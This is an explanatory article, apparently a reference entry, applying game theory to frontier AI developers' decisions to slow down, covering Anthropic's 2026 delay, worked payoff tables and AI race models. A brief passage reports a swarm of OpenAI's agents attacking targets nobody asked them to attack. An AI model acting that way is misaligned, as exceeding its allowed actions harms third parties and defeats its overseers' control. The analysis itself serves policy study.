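# Fundamental versus strategic uncertainty in decisions to slow frontier AI development

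## The two uncertainties in a decision to slow down

A frontier developer is a company (such as Anthropic or OpenAI) or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Before each new system, it can build as fast as its money, chips and staff allow, or it can slow down. Slowing, which many writers call pacing, means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than one could, and ranges from a short delay to a full stop. It is costly because customers and investors may move to developers that carry on. Whether it is worth the cost depends heavily on two things the developer does not know: whether advances in AI are speeding up further advances, and whether its rivals would slow too.

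Anthropic made such a choice in November 2026. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones. The slowdown is partial, because smaller-scale research inside the company continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

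Self-accelerating progress is AI progress that speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves AI. It is more commonly called recursive self-improvement, a term with a loose and a strict sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses it loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a process that has already begun, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Scientific American uses it strictly, for the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Programming at Anthropic is an example of the loose sense. Tom's Hardware reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the output of Anthropic's engineers was roughly eight times its level before 2025. These figures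 don't show whether progress itself has sped up. Programmers can produce far more code while large experiments take as long as before, so the speed of progress has to be measured separately.

### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about rivals

Economists knew about these two kinds of uncertainty long before AI. A depositor deciding whether to pull her savings out of a bank may not know whether the bank's loans are sound or whether other depositors are about to withdraw. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, treat bank runs and currency crises as games in which a player's payoff depends on her own action, on the actions of others and on "fundamentals", facts about the economy that she does not know for certain. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, distinguish fundamental uncertainty, which concerns the facts that directly affect payoffs,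 from strategic uncertainty, which concerns the behaviour of the other players.

The formal definitions in Angeletos and Lian (2016), in *Incomplete Information in Macroeconomics*, add a useful precision. Write θ for the facts that set one player's payoff, Θ for the spread of such facts over all players, and K for the spread of the players' actions. A player faces fundamental uncertainty if, given her information, she is still unsure of θ or Θ, and strategic uncertainty if she is still unsure of K. Uncertainty in this sense belongs to a particular player at the moment of choice. A developer with good internal measurements may face little fundamental uncertainty on a day when a government faces a great deal. (Game theorists also use "strategic uncertainty" for doubt about what others would do outside equilibrium, which is a different idea.)

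For a developer deciding whether to slow down, fundamental uncertainty is about whether progress is self-accelerating and how dangerous that is, and strategic uncertainty is about whether rivals will also slow down. The economists' games don't fit this case perfectly. In those games nobody chooses the fundamentals, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of AI depends on what developers do and rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice". The theory still applies if we treat the fundamental as how much danger a given speed and amount of safety work produce, which nobody chooses, and treat the speed and safety work as the developers' actions.

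The fundamental uncertainty is about whether AI progress is self-accelerating and whether that is dangerous. Progress could accelerate harmlessly if safeguards improved at the same rate, and a system could do great damage even if the field advanced at a steady pace. In September 2026, Amodei gave a separate reason for slowing down on each question. He wrote that AI's growing role in building AI had sped up progress since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Better measurements of speed would test the claim about acceleration but not the claim about control.

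The strategic side divides into three questions.

- **What can the rival do?** A rival that is far enough behind cannot take the lead during a short delay, whatever it wants. *America First*, an essay of August 2026, makes this point about China: the case for coordinating with it presumes that China could otherwise overtake the United States.
- **What is the rival doing?** A rival that could train a larger model this month may or may not have started.
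- **What does the rival intend?** It might stop when others stop, or use their delay to pull ahead, and an inspection of its data centres today would not reveal which.

The answers can depend on what the decision-maker chooses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because American companies' models would be less capable.

Two kinds of transparency correspond to the two uncertainties. Progress transparency is disclosure of how fast AI is advancing and how much of the advance is due to AI itself. Rival transparency is disclosure of a rival's capabilities, present actions or intentions. A single publication can provide both. Everyone learns about the state of the art from Anthropic's figure on code, for example, and OpenAI also learns about a rival. The speed of news about a rival's actions matters as well as its accuracy. Detection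 lag is the time between a rival breaking (or joining) a slowdown and others learning of it. If a rival secretly restarts training in March and the others find out when its model appears in September, the lag is six months.

### When an uncertainty is binding

An uncertainty is binding if at least one possible way of resolving it would change the decision. Suppose a developer plans to race. Its fundamental uncertainty is binding if it would slow down on learning that progress is self-accelerating and dangerous, and its strategic uncertainty is binding if it would slow down on learning that its rivals will. It might also slow down only if it learned both things, in which case resolving one uncertainty alone would not change its decision.

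An uncertainty can be large without being binding, as a small game from Awaya and Krishna illustrates. Two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. The value of θ is −1, 0.75 or 2, with equal probability. One player knows θ. The other sees only a signal, which is always bad when θ is −1, always good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when θ is 0.75. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the poorly informed player invests only after a good signal, and the informed player invests when θ is 0.75 or 2.

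After a good signal, the less informed player cannot tell whether θ is 0.75 or 2, but she would invest either way, so her doubt is "irrelevant for her decision". The informed player needs to know her move only when θ is 0.75, since at −1 or 2 his best action is the same whatever she does. At 0.75 he knows the state of the world but still has an even chance of investing alone, and he earns 0.25 on average while she earns 0.375. A developer that has measured acceleration perfectly, among rivals that rely on rumour, is in a similar position to the informed player.

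If "invest" is read as "slow" and θ rises with the danger, the same payoffs divide danger into three ranges, following Morris and Shin's division of the investment game. Whatever its rival does, a player does best to race in the low-risk range (θ below 0) and to slow in the high-risk range (θ above 1). In the middle range, it does best to match its rival, and only there can strategic uncertainty affect the decision of a player that knows θ. Fundamental uncertainty can affect the decision of a player that does not know which range it is in.

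There is a third possibility, that neither uncertainty matters because developers would race even if they knew everything. If the danger is small, racing harms nobody. The more troubling case arises when a developer gains from its rival slowing, whether or not it slows itself. Morris and Shin consider a variant of their game in which each player receives an extra δ whenever the other invests, which here means slowing. Suppose both players know that δ is 0.5 and θ is −0.2. If both slow, each gets 0.3, and if both race, each gets 0. A player that races while the other slows gets 0.5, and one that slows alone gets −1.2. Racing is better for each player whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and disclosure would not help, because the players have nothing left to learn. They would need something that changes the payoffs,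 such as a law with penalties.

The result of the test also depends on how much slowing is at stake. Anthropic began a delay of some weeks without waiting for its rivals, so doubt about them did not stop it. But according to the summary in eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* (June 2026), the company says a longer pause by one company would have limited effect if other well-funded laboratories raced ahead. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If one takes him at his word, the decision to stop completely would depend on a fact about the world.

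### Private knowledge and common knowledge

Uncertainty about the world also creates uncertainty about rivals. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui 2024) studies players who receive signals of unknown reliability and prepare for the worst case. In the paper's opening example, a project succeeds only if conditions are good and more than two thirds of the players invest. Even a player with an encouraging signal does not invest, because half of the others may have received a discouraging one. With no signals, it would be an equilibrium for everyone to invest. If developers are as cautious as Ui's players, publishing figures of unknown reliability on AI progress could make coordination harder than publishing nothing.

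Reliable figures do not remove the problem either if each player holds them privately. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Angeletos and Lian contrast this with mutual knowledge, where everyone knows the fact but may not know that the others do. Suppose two developers each find, in private tests, that progress is dangerously self-accelerating. Neither knows what the other has found, so each may still expect the other to race. If an institute that both trust announces the finding to them in one room, each then knows that the other knows it.

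The investment game without the extra δ shows how much this can matter. Suppose each player sees θ privately, with a tiny error. A player who reads a value below 0 stays out. A player who reads a value just above 0 would gain slightly if both invested, but he thinks there is about an even chance that the other has read a lower value and will stay out. He stays out too, because the risk of losing nearly 1 outweighs a gain of nearly 0. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher readings, and so on up to one half, however small the error. When θ is 0.4, both players know that each would gain about 0.4 if they invested together, yet neither invests.

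If an announcement makes that 0.4 common knowledge, investing together becomes an equilibrium, but staying out together is one too, so joint investment isn't guaranteed. At a θ of 0.6, an announcement can hurt, because private readings would have led both players to invest and common knowledge brings back the possibility that both stay out. Morris and Shin use a related argument to explain why markets react strongly when central bankers state the obvious. Listeners learn something about what everyone else now believes, as well as the content of the statement.

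The listeners must also believe the announcement. Morris and Shin ask whether players could tell each other their readings when the game includes the extra payoff δ. If δ is zero or negative, honest reports are an equilibrium and lead to the efficient result. If δ is positive, as it surely is between competing developers, each player wants the other to invest regardless of what he plans to do himself. Fully honest reports are then no longer an equilibrium, though partly informative talk may still help. Rivals therefore have a reason to discount a developer's warning of danger, even if it is right. Amodei proposes to address the verification problem with embedded evaluators, outside experts to whom each frontier company would give the same access as an employee.

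### Who decides, and what evidence bears on the choice

Only a few companies and governments can decide to slow frontier AI development. A handful of American companies build frontier systems, Chinese companies compete with them, and the US and Chinese governments can regulate their own companies or negotiate with each other. Amodei arranges his proposals by who would have to act, from steps one company can take alone, to common limits among companies in democracies, which he thinks will need government support for legal reasons, to agreements with authoritarian states. An uncertainty may constrain one of these decision-makers but not another. For example, a law could remove American companies' doubts about each other without resolving Washington's doubts about Beijing.

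People disagree about how much that doubt about Beijing should count. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he favours slowing down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

The best test would be to remove one uncertainty, leave the other in place and see whether the decision changed. Nobody can run that experiment on frontier developers, but several kinds of evidence approximate it. One uncertainty can be removed on paper, in a worked numerical game or in formal models of races that can end in disaster, but the results are only as reliable as the payoffs assumed. Laboratory experiments expose people to uncertain risks and uncertain partners, at stakes far below those of AI. Measurements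 of acceleration indicate how much fundamental uncertainty remains, and the available means of observing rivals indicate how much strategic uncertainty could be removed. The conduct of developers and governments in 2026, from an open letter in July to the calls for slowing in September, shows choices made under both uncertainties at once, though the reasons given in public may not be the real ones. Earlier cases in which states learned about a hazard or a rival come closest to this experiment.

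## A worked game: when each uncertainty decides the outcome

In the investment game, a player who stays out earns nothing and risks nothing. A developer that races doesn't have that protection, because either developer can cause a disaster that ruins both. The game below includes the chance of disaster in its payoffs. It was made up for this reference, with numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

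### Payoffs and ranges

Two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow or to race. The chance of disaster is h if both race, h/2 if only one races, and zero if both slow. Disaster leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, each earns 10 if both slow and 8 if both race, because haste hurts them both. If only one races, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. A developer's expected payoff is what it earns without disaster multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

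| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 10 | 4(1 − h/2) |
| **Race** | 12(1 − h/2) | 8(1 − h) |

If a developer thinks its rival will slow with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p + (1 − p)(4 − 2h) from slowing and p(12 − 6h) + (1 − p)(8 − 8h) from racing. Subtracting the second from the first gives p(6h − 2) + (1 − p)(6h − 4), which simplifies to 6h − 4 + 2p. Slowing is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least 2 − 3h.

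Racing adds 6h of expected loss from disaster whatever the rival does. It gains 2 against a rival that slows (12 instead of 10) and 4 against a rival that races (8 instead of 4). If 6h is less than 2, racing is better in both cases, so the low-risk range ends at h = 1/3. If 6h is more than 4, slowing is better in both cases, so the high-risk range begins at h = 2/3. In the middle range, a developer does best to match its rival. At h = 0.4, slowing is the better choice if the developer is more than 80% sure that the rival will slow. That threshold falls to 50% at h = 0.5 and 20% at h = 0.6.

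Three values of h show what each range looks like.

| h | Both slow | Races alone | Falls behind | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | No conflict |

The names are standard. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which sorts AI risks by the kind of game they resemble, lists all three among six canonical symmetric games. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will settle for a hare if he doubts the other will hunt the stag. In a game of no conflict, each player's best choice is also best for both.

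The assumed payoffs determine how wide the middle range is, and so how much doubt about rivals can matter. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) built a similar game in which each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives that player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both. If the damage from two projects adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other does, so there is no middle range. When r is below 1/2, both players gain if both start. Between 1/2 and 1 they face a prisoner's dilemma, and above 1 each does best to hold back regardless.

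Conitzer then assumes the opposite, that two projects are no more dangerous than one, because if one would end in ruin, so would the other. Now every value of r above 1 gives a stag hunt, however large the danger. He compares the players to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if he lived alone, but once the other lights some, the house will burn or not whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy his own. The argument that a company should build dangerous AI because others will build it anyway depends on an assumption of this kind. If each project adds danger, the argument is weaker. In the worked game the dangers add up, and the middle range exists only because a developer loses more by falling behind than it gains by pulling ahead.

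Conitzer's game also has a range in which both players are better off racing. The worked game has no such range, because even at h = 0 joint racing earns 8 and joint slowing earns 10. If faster AI brought enough benefit to raise the 8 above 10, both players would be better off racing when the risk is low, so racing there would not be a problem to solve.

### What each answer is worth

The value of a piece of information is how much a developer expects to gain by learning it before choosing. Suppose p is 0.5 and h averages 0.45. The formula gives 6(0.45) − 4 + 1 = −0.3, so without more information the developer races.

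In Case A, h is either 0.8 or 0.1, with equal probability. If the developer learns that h is 0.8, the formula gives 1.8, so it slows and earns 1.8 more than by racing. If it learns that h is 0.1, it races as planned and gains nothing. Learning h is worth half of 1.8, or 0.9. If the developer instead learns what the rival will do, it still knows only the average danger, 0.45. If the rival will slow, slowing is better by 6(0.45) − 2 = 0.7. If the rival will race, the developer races as planned and gains nothing. Learning the rival's choice is worth half of 0.7, or 0.35.

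In Case A, resolving either uncertainty could change the developer's decision. But once the developer knows whether h is 0.8 or 0.1, its best choice no longer depends on what the rival does. Uncertainty about the rival therefore matters here only because the developer doesn't know how great the danger is.

In Case B, h is 0.5 or 0.4, again with equal probability, so its average is 0.45. At 0.5 slowing and racing are equally good, and at 0.4 racing is better by 0.6. Neither value gives the developer a reason to switch from racing, so learning h is worth 0. Learning the rival's choice is still worth 0.35, because that value depends only on the average of h.

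Fundamental uncertainty alone can also decide the outcome. In Case C, h is 0.8 with probability one quarter and 0.1 with probability three quarters, for an average of 0.275. That average lies in the low-risk range, so the developer would race even if it knew the rival would slow.

| | Possible values of h | Value of learning h | Value of learning the rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.8 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.9 | 0.35 |
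| Case B | 0.5 or 0.4, equally likely | 0 | 0.35 |
| Case C | 0.8 (one in four) or 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 |

The cases give different results because the possible dangers are spread differently across the ranges. A government that thinks self-accelerating progress will prove either nearly harmless or catastrophic gains most from measuring the danger, while one already sure of a moderate danger gains most from learning what its rivals will do. These results don't depend on p being 0.5. In Case A, learning h is worth more than learning the rival's choice for every value of p. In Case B, learning h is worth at most 0.15, when p is 0.65, and learning the rival's choice is then worth about 0.46.

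These calculations need odds for h and p, but a real decision-maker may not have odds it trusts. Ui finds that when players are unsure how good their information is, more of them choose whichever action has a constant payoff, while information they know to be poor has a different effect. Neither action has a constant payoff in the worked game. A developer that prepares for the worst compares the payoff from falling behind, 4(1 − h/2), with the payoff from a joint race, 8(1 − h), using the highest h it thinks possible. It slows if that h is above 2/3, so it would slow in Case A without further news and race in Case B. For a decision-maker this cautious, ruling out the highest estimates of danger matters more than refining the average.

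### When both developers hear the news

So far only one developer has learned anything, and its rival has carried on as before. Now suppose an institute that both developers trust publishes the value of h.

If the institute announces 0.8, both slow and each earns 10. A developer that learned this privately would also slow, but half the time its rival would race, so it would average only 6.2. If the institute announces 0.5, mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, and the announcement alone doesn't settle which will happen. To slow, each developer needs some reason to expect the other to slow too, which rival transparency could help provide. If the institute announces 0.1, both race and earn 7.2 each, although each would earn 10 if both slowed.

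This is a prisoner's dilemma again, so disclosure cannot help at 0.1, but a large enough penalty for racing can. Racing gains a developer 1.4 if its rival slows and 3.4 if its rival races. A penalty above 3.4 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 1.4 and 3.4 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which joint slowing is stable but can still fail if the developers doubt each other. A penalty in this range therefore makes rival transparency useful. In models of continuing development, the threat of a renewed race can partly substitute for a penalty if the detection lag is short enough.

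The announcement can also change what a developer wants its rival to believe. A developer that privately knows h is 0.1 races and averages 9.3 against a rival that slows half the time. Publishing h would lower that average to 7.2, while convincing the rival that h is 0.8 would raise it to 11.4. A developer that finds the danger is low therefore has a reason to keep quiet and a reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes rivals discount its warnings.

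Public news can leave both developers worse off, a general point that Awaya and Krishna credit to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In Case A, suppose both developers know only that h averages 0.45. Joint slowing is stable at that average and earns each of them 10. Once an institute has promised to publish h, each can expect 10 if h turns out to be 0.8 and 7.2 if it is 0.1, or 8.6 on average. The average falls because the reassuring value, 0.1, would end the slowdown. If the developers had been racing, however, each would have earned 4.4, and publication would nearly double that. Whether progress transparency helps in Case A therefore depends on whether a slowdown is already in place.

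Even very accurate private measurements have the same weakness here as in the investment game. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, gives the general rule that each player switches where it would be indifferent if its rival were equally likely to choose either action. In the worked game that point is h = 0.5. When h is between 1/3 and 1/2, both developers race, although both slowing would be stable if the danger were common knowledge. At h = 0.4, each developer's payoff is 5.2 lower than if both slowed.

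Public news also influences players more than its accuracy warrants. Levin works through a model by Morris and Shin in which each player wants to choose well given the facts and also to stay close to what others choose. Suppose the two aims count equally, and a player has one public and one private signal of the same accuracy. The player should give each signal a weight of one half when estimating the facts, but gives the public signal a weight of two thirds when choosing an action, because it also helps to predict what others will do. If staying close to others counts for three quarters of the total, slightly improving a public signal does harm when it is less than one eighth as precise as private ones, because everyone then relies more on a signal with the same error. Laboratory experiments test whether people treat public and private information differently. If developers behave as the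 model predicts, one widely read estimate of AI acceleration could influence them more than better private evidence.

### When acceleration raises the prize

Acceleration affects the benefits of AI and the advantage of being ahead, as well as the danger. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI able to fully build its successors could do enormous good but could also increase the risk of losing control. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge, and that an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months, could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals that foresaw this might take or threaten pre-emptive action.

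Suppose the payoff from racing alone rises from 12 to W. Racing against a rival that slows then has a higher expected payoff than slowing when W(1 − h/2) is more than 10. This requires W above about 13.3 at h = 0.5 and about 16.7 at h = 0.8. Even if a joint race were certain to end in disaster, so that racing alone carried an even chance of it, a W above 20 would be enough. These thresholds assume that disaster means losing everything at stake, a payoff of 0. If disaster had a payoff of −10 instead, the threshold at h = 0.8 would be about 23.3.

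Suppose progress is self-accelerating, which raises h to 0.8 and W to 20. If a developer expects its rival to slow, it now earns 12 by racing and 10 by slowing. If it expects its rival to race, slowing is still better, earning 2.4 rather than 1.6. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Slowing is the better choice only if p is 2/7 or less, so good evidence that the rival is slowing becomes a reason to race. At p = 0.5 the developer races whatever it learns about h, so in Case A the value of learning h falls from 0.9 to 0.

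The Chicken result assumes that a joint race still pays only 8(1 − h). If the larger prize also raises the payoff from a joint race in proportion, then at h = 0.8 racing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does once W passes 18. The developers are then back in a prisoner's dilemma, although with the smaller prize, knowing that h = 0.8 would have been enough to stop them both.

How bad it is to fall behind matters separately from how much a developer gains by getting ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. In the worked game, if the developer that falls behind earns 1 instead of 4, racing remains the better response to a racing rival until h reaches about 0.93. This leaves almost no high-risk range in which both would slow regardless of what the other did.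 Joint slowing and joint racing are both stable throughout the middle range, which is now wider, so doubt about the rival matters at levels of danger where it previously didn't.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They assume that a winner that raced loses control 15% of the time. Under their formulas, if the states are evenly matched and the winner takes all, racing is the only stable outcome when the harm from losing control is below about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. When the harm is above about 8.9 times that value, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Between the two figures, either joint racing or a joint pause is stable. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The exact figures depend on the assumed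 15% and on how much racing improves the odds of winning, but the direction is the same as in the worked game.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two motives to race. One is the prize for arriving early, and the other is that each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed imposes on all. In his illustrative model, three racing companies run a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common rule on how much computing power goes to research reduces that to 6%. Removing the prize reduces it to 12%, while making each company count all the danger it adds, with the prize still in place, reduces it only to 33%. Gan set the strength of the prize so that companies would spend half their computing power on research, so the model partly assumes the prize's importance. The common rule also reduces the risk much more than restraint by a single company,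 whose rivals slow only part of the way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is less likely than it may seem to gain the power to take control over everyone else. If they are right, the prize, W, is smaller than many developers and governments believe, and evidence of that could do more to encourage a slowdown than further evidence of danger. Fundamental uncertainty therefore covers the size of the prize as well as the danger, and a report that measured only how fast AI was advancing could lead a worried reader to slow down and an ambitious one to speed up.

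### When the better-informed player earns less

Even when the prize is fixed, a developer with perfect knowledge of the danger can do worse than a rival with a rough idea of it. A three-state example from Awaya and Krishna shows how. "Invest" again means "slow", so slowing alone gives a payoff of θ − 1. The value of θ is −1, m or 2 with equal probability, and m, previously 0.75, can now be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. The informed developer knows θ. The other sees only a good or bad signal, which is reliable when θ is −1 or 2 but equally likely to be good or bad when θ is m.

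Eliminating choices that cannot pay leaves a single equilibrium.

1. The informed developer races at −1 and slows at 2, whatever it expects of the other.
2. After a bad signal, the other developer thinks −1 twice as likely as m. Slowing would lose 2 at −1, where the informed developer races, and would gain at most m in the middle state. Since (2/3)(−2) + m/3 is negative, it races.
3. After a good signal, it thinks 2 twice as likely as m. Slowing earns 2 in the first case and at worst loses 1 − m in the second, so it slows.
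4. At m, the informed developer now faces a rival that slows half the time. Slowing is worth m/2 + (m − 1)/2, or m − 1/2, which is positive, so it slows.

The two developers earn the same at −1 and at 2. At m, the informed developer earns m − 1/2 on average and its rival earns m/2, which is (1 − m)/2 more. The informed developer slows alone in one game out of six, while its rival never slows alone.

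Awaya and Krishna's theorem extends this to a danger θ that can take any value, following a normal distribution. One player again knows θ exactly, and the other sees only a good or bad signal, which becomes more likely to be good than bad once θ passes a tipping point ν between 1/2 and 1. If the distribution of θ is wide enough and the signal switches sharply enough around ν, there is a unique equilibrium, in which the poorly informed player gets the higher payoff. The informed player starts slowing at a value of θ slightly below ν, where the other's signal is still more often bad than good, so the informed player slows alone more often than the other does. The switch must be sharp because the poorly informed player would make more mistakes with a blurred signal. In the paper's numerical illustration, with ν at 0.75, the result holds when the standard deviation of the switch is below 0.2.

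The result also depends on the middle state lying above 1/2. If m is 0.2, slowing at m would give the informed developer an average payoff of −0.3, so it races and earns 0. The other developer still slows after a good signal, because it thinks θ is probably 2. At m it therefore slows alone half the time, for an average payoff of −0.4, and better information becomes an advantage. The theorem's conclusion reverses in the same way when ν is below 1/2.

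The worked game has the same structure, because its gain from slowing is twice the payoff from investing when θ = 3h − 1. The three states become h = 0, about 0.58 and 1, and the middle state is above 1/2 in both h and θ. The stakes at 0.58 are larger than in the original example, since a developer that slows alone gives its rival a lead. With the middle state at 0.58, the informed developer averages 6.4 and its rival 9.25. If the middle state is h = 0.4 instead, the informed developer races and averages 7.2, and its rival averages 4.

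None of this means that a developer should avoid measuring acceleration. Awaya and Krishna compare two players in one game, and do not claim that the informed player would be better off knowing less. The informed developer's problem at 0.58 is that its rival knows less than it does. If both knew the danger, and each knew that the other did, they could both slow and earn 10, but they could also both race out of fear of each other and earn 3.3.

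## Models of AI races with a risk of disaster

In the worked game, each developer chooses once, without seeing what the other does. Real developers can slow down, watch whether a rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. Two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh include this back-and-forth. Both isolate strategic uncertainty by assuming that the firms know exactly how dangerous the technology is. When these firms fail to slow down, the cause is therefore doubt about the rival or a preference for racing.

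### A race that each firm can leave only once

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is motivated by statements from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they wanted to slow down if everyone else would. In the model, two firms start with equally advanced technology and advance at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard, depends only on the leading firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and each keeps earning profits from the technology it has built. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

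Fudenberg and Koh's main result is a limit on how far the race can go. A firm that always believes its rival is about to stop keeps racing until its profit would no longer grow faster than the hazard. Such a firm is too optimistic, because its rival is in fact still advancing. Working backwards, they prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past the point where the optimistic firm would stop.

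1. Suppose the race has reached that point and one firm has stopped. Even a lead over a rival that stands still is no longer worth the extra danger, so the other firm stops too.
2. Each firm can foresee this response. If it stops, its rival will see the stop and follow.
3. Stopping therefore brings safety at once. Continuing would be worth less even if the rival stood still, so each firm prefers to stop.

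The same argument covers more than two firms, since each one that stops knows that the others will see it and react in turn.

The ceiling can still be high. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a prize that grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of technology, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the prize evenly, they stop at a technology level of 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. If a firm's share depends on its lead, the ceiling can rise to about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8. There is also a floor, about 1.9 in this example, which is the level where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Even with perfect transparency about stopping, the firms take risks that neither would take without the rivalry.

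### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection lag. The news is reliable, but until it arrives a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped. While a firm that stops first waits for its rival to notice, its profits shrink as the rival pulls ahead, and disaster can still strike. If the average lag is too long, stopping alone is never worthwhile, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Stopping together can also remain an equilibrium.

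A numerical example shows how much delay the firms can tolerate. The unit of time is the average time a race would last before disaster, so the hazard rate is 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α = 0.5 through its own progress and shrinks at rate β = 0.25 through its rival's, and the firm discounts future profit at rate r = 0.1. Racing forever is worth 1/(r + 1 − α + β), or about 1.18 times current profit. Stopping together is worth 1/r, or 10 times current profit. Stopping alone against a rival that never notices is worth about 0.74 times current profit.

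With these numbers, a firm does better by stopping first as long as its rival takes less than 15 units of time on average to notice, which is 15 times the length of the average race. The firms can tolerate such a long lag because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. A one-in-sixteen chance that the rival notices before a disaster is enough to justify stopping.

When the lag is short enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would rather stop second and keep a small lead. Both firms may therefore continue past the ceiling, each waiting for the other to stop, which economists call a war of attrition. A short lag limits the lead a firm can gain by holding out, while every moment that both firms delay makes both worse off. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the lag is short enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

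### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm believe that its rival may be a type that never stops. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. They study a case in which each rational firm would like to stop immediately if the other does too.

Firms can end this race by stopping together at a time both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows. Faster news has opposite effects on these two ways of stopping.

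A firm that is supposed to stop at an agreed time may be tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. This protects it against a rival that never stops, and the only downside is the danger it runs while it waits for the news. Faster news shortens the wait and so reduces that danger, which makes the joint stop harder to sustain. Faster news also makes it more attractive to stop first, because the rival responds sooner and the firm has less time to fall behind.

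This gives three zones of trust.

- **Low trust:** every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- **Medium trust:** an immediate joint stop is an equilibrium, but so is an endless race, because neither firm will stop first.
- **High trust:** stopping first pays if the rival is likely enough to hold out, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever.

The paper applies the payoffs above to a case where the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The table gives the firm's expected payoffs at three lags. The first two payoff columns assume that a rational rival will stop at the agreed time, and the last two assume that it races until it sees a stop.

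| Average lag | Stop at the agreed time | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 | Joint stop or endless race |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Endless race only |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 | One firm can stop and the other follow |

At an average lag of 3, stopping at the agreed time is better than waiting for confirmation. Once the lag falls below about 2.3, waiting is better, so the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56, when news arrives quickly enough. Between those two lags, as at a lag of 1, better transparency makes disaster certain.

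Faster news only partly solves this problem. Even with immediate news, the paper's formula gives a probability of up to 30% that two rational firms that trust each other this little would race forever. If each firm thought the other had a 50% chance of being rational, the upper bound would be below 0.3%.

These companies need so little trust because disaster comes quickly in the example and a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. With immediate news, the high-trust zone begins at about 5%, but it would begin at about 13% if the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1. Because the percentages depend on the assumed hazard, they matter less than the direction of the effects. Faster monitoring makes the decision easier for a company that pauses first, but it could tempt distrustful companies that have agreed to pause on a set date to wait and see whether the others have paused.

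The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that if systems remained dangerous after development ended, a firm would stop only when the hazard was growing fast enough relative to its existing level. A uniformly higher hazard would then prolong the race, because firms facing severe danger have less future profit to protect.

### Firms that can change speed

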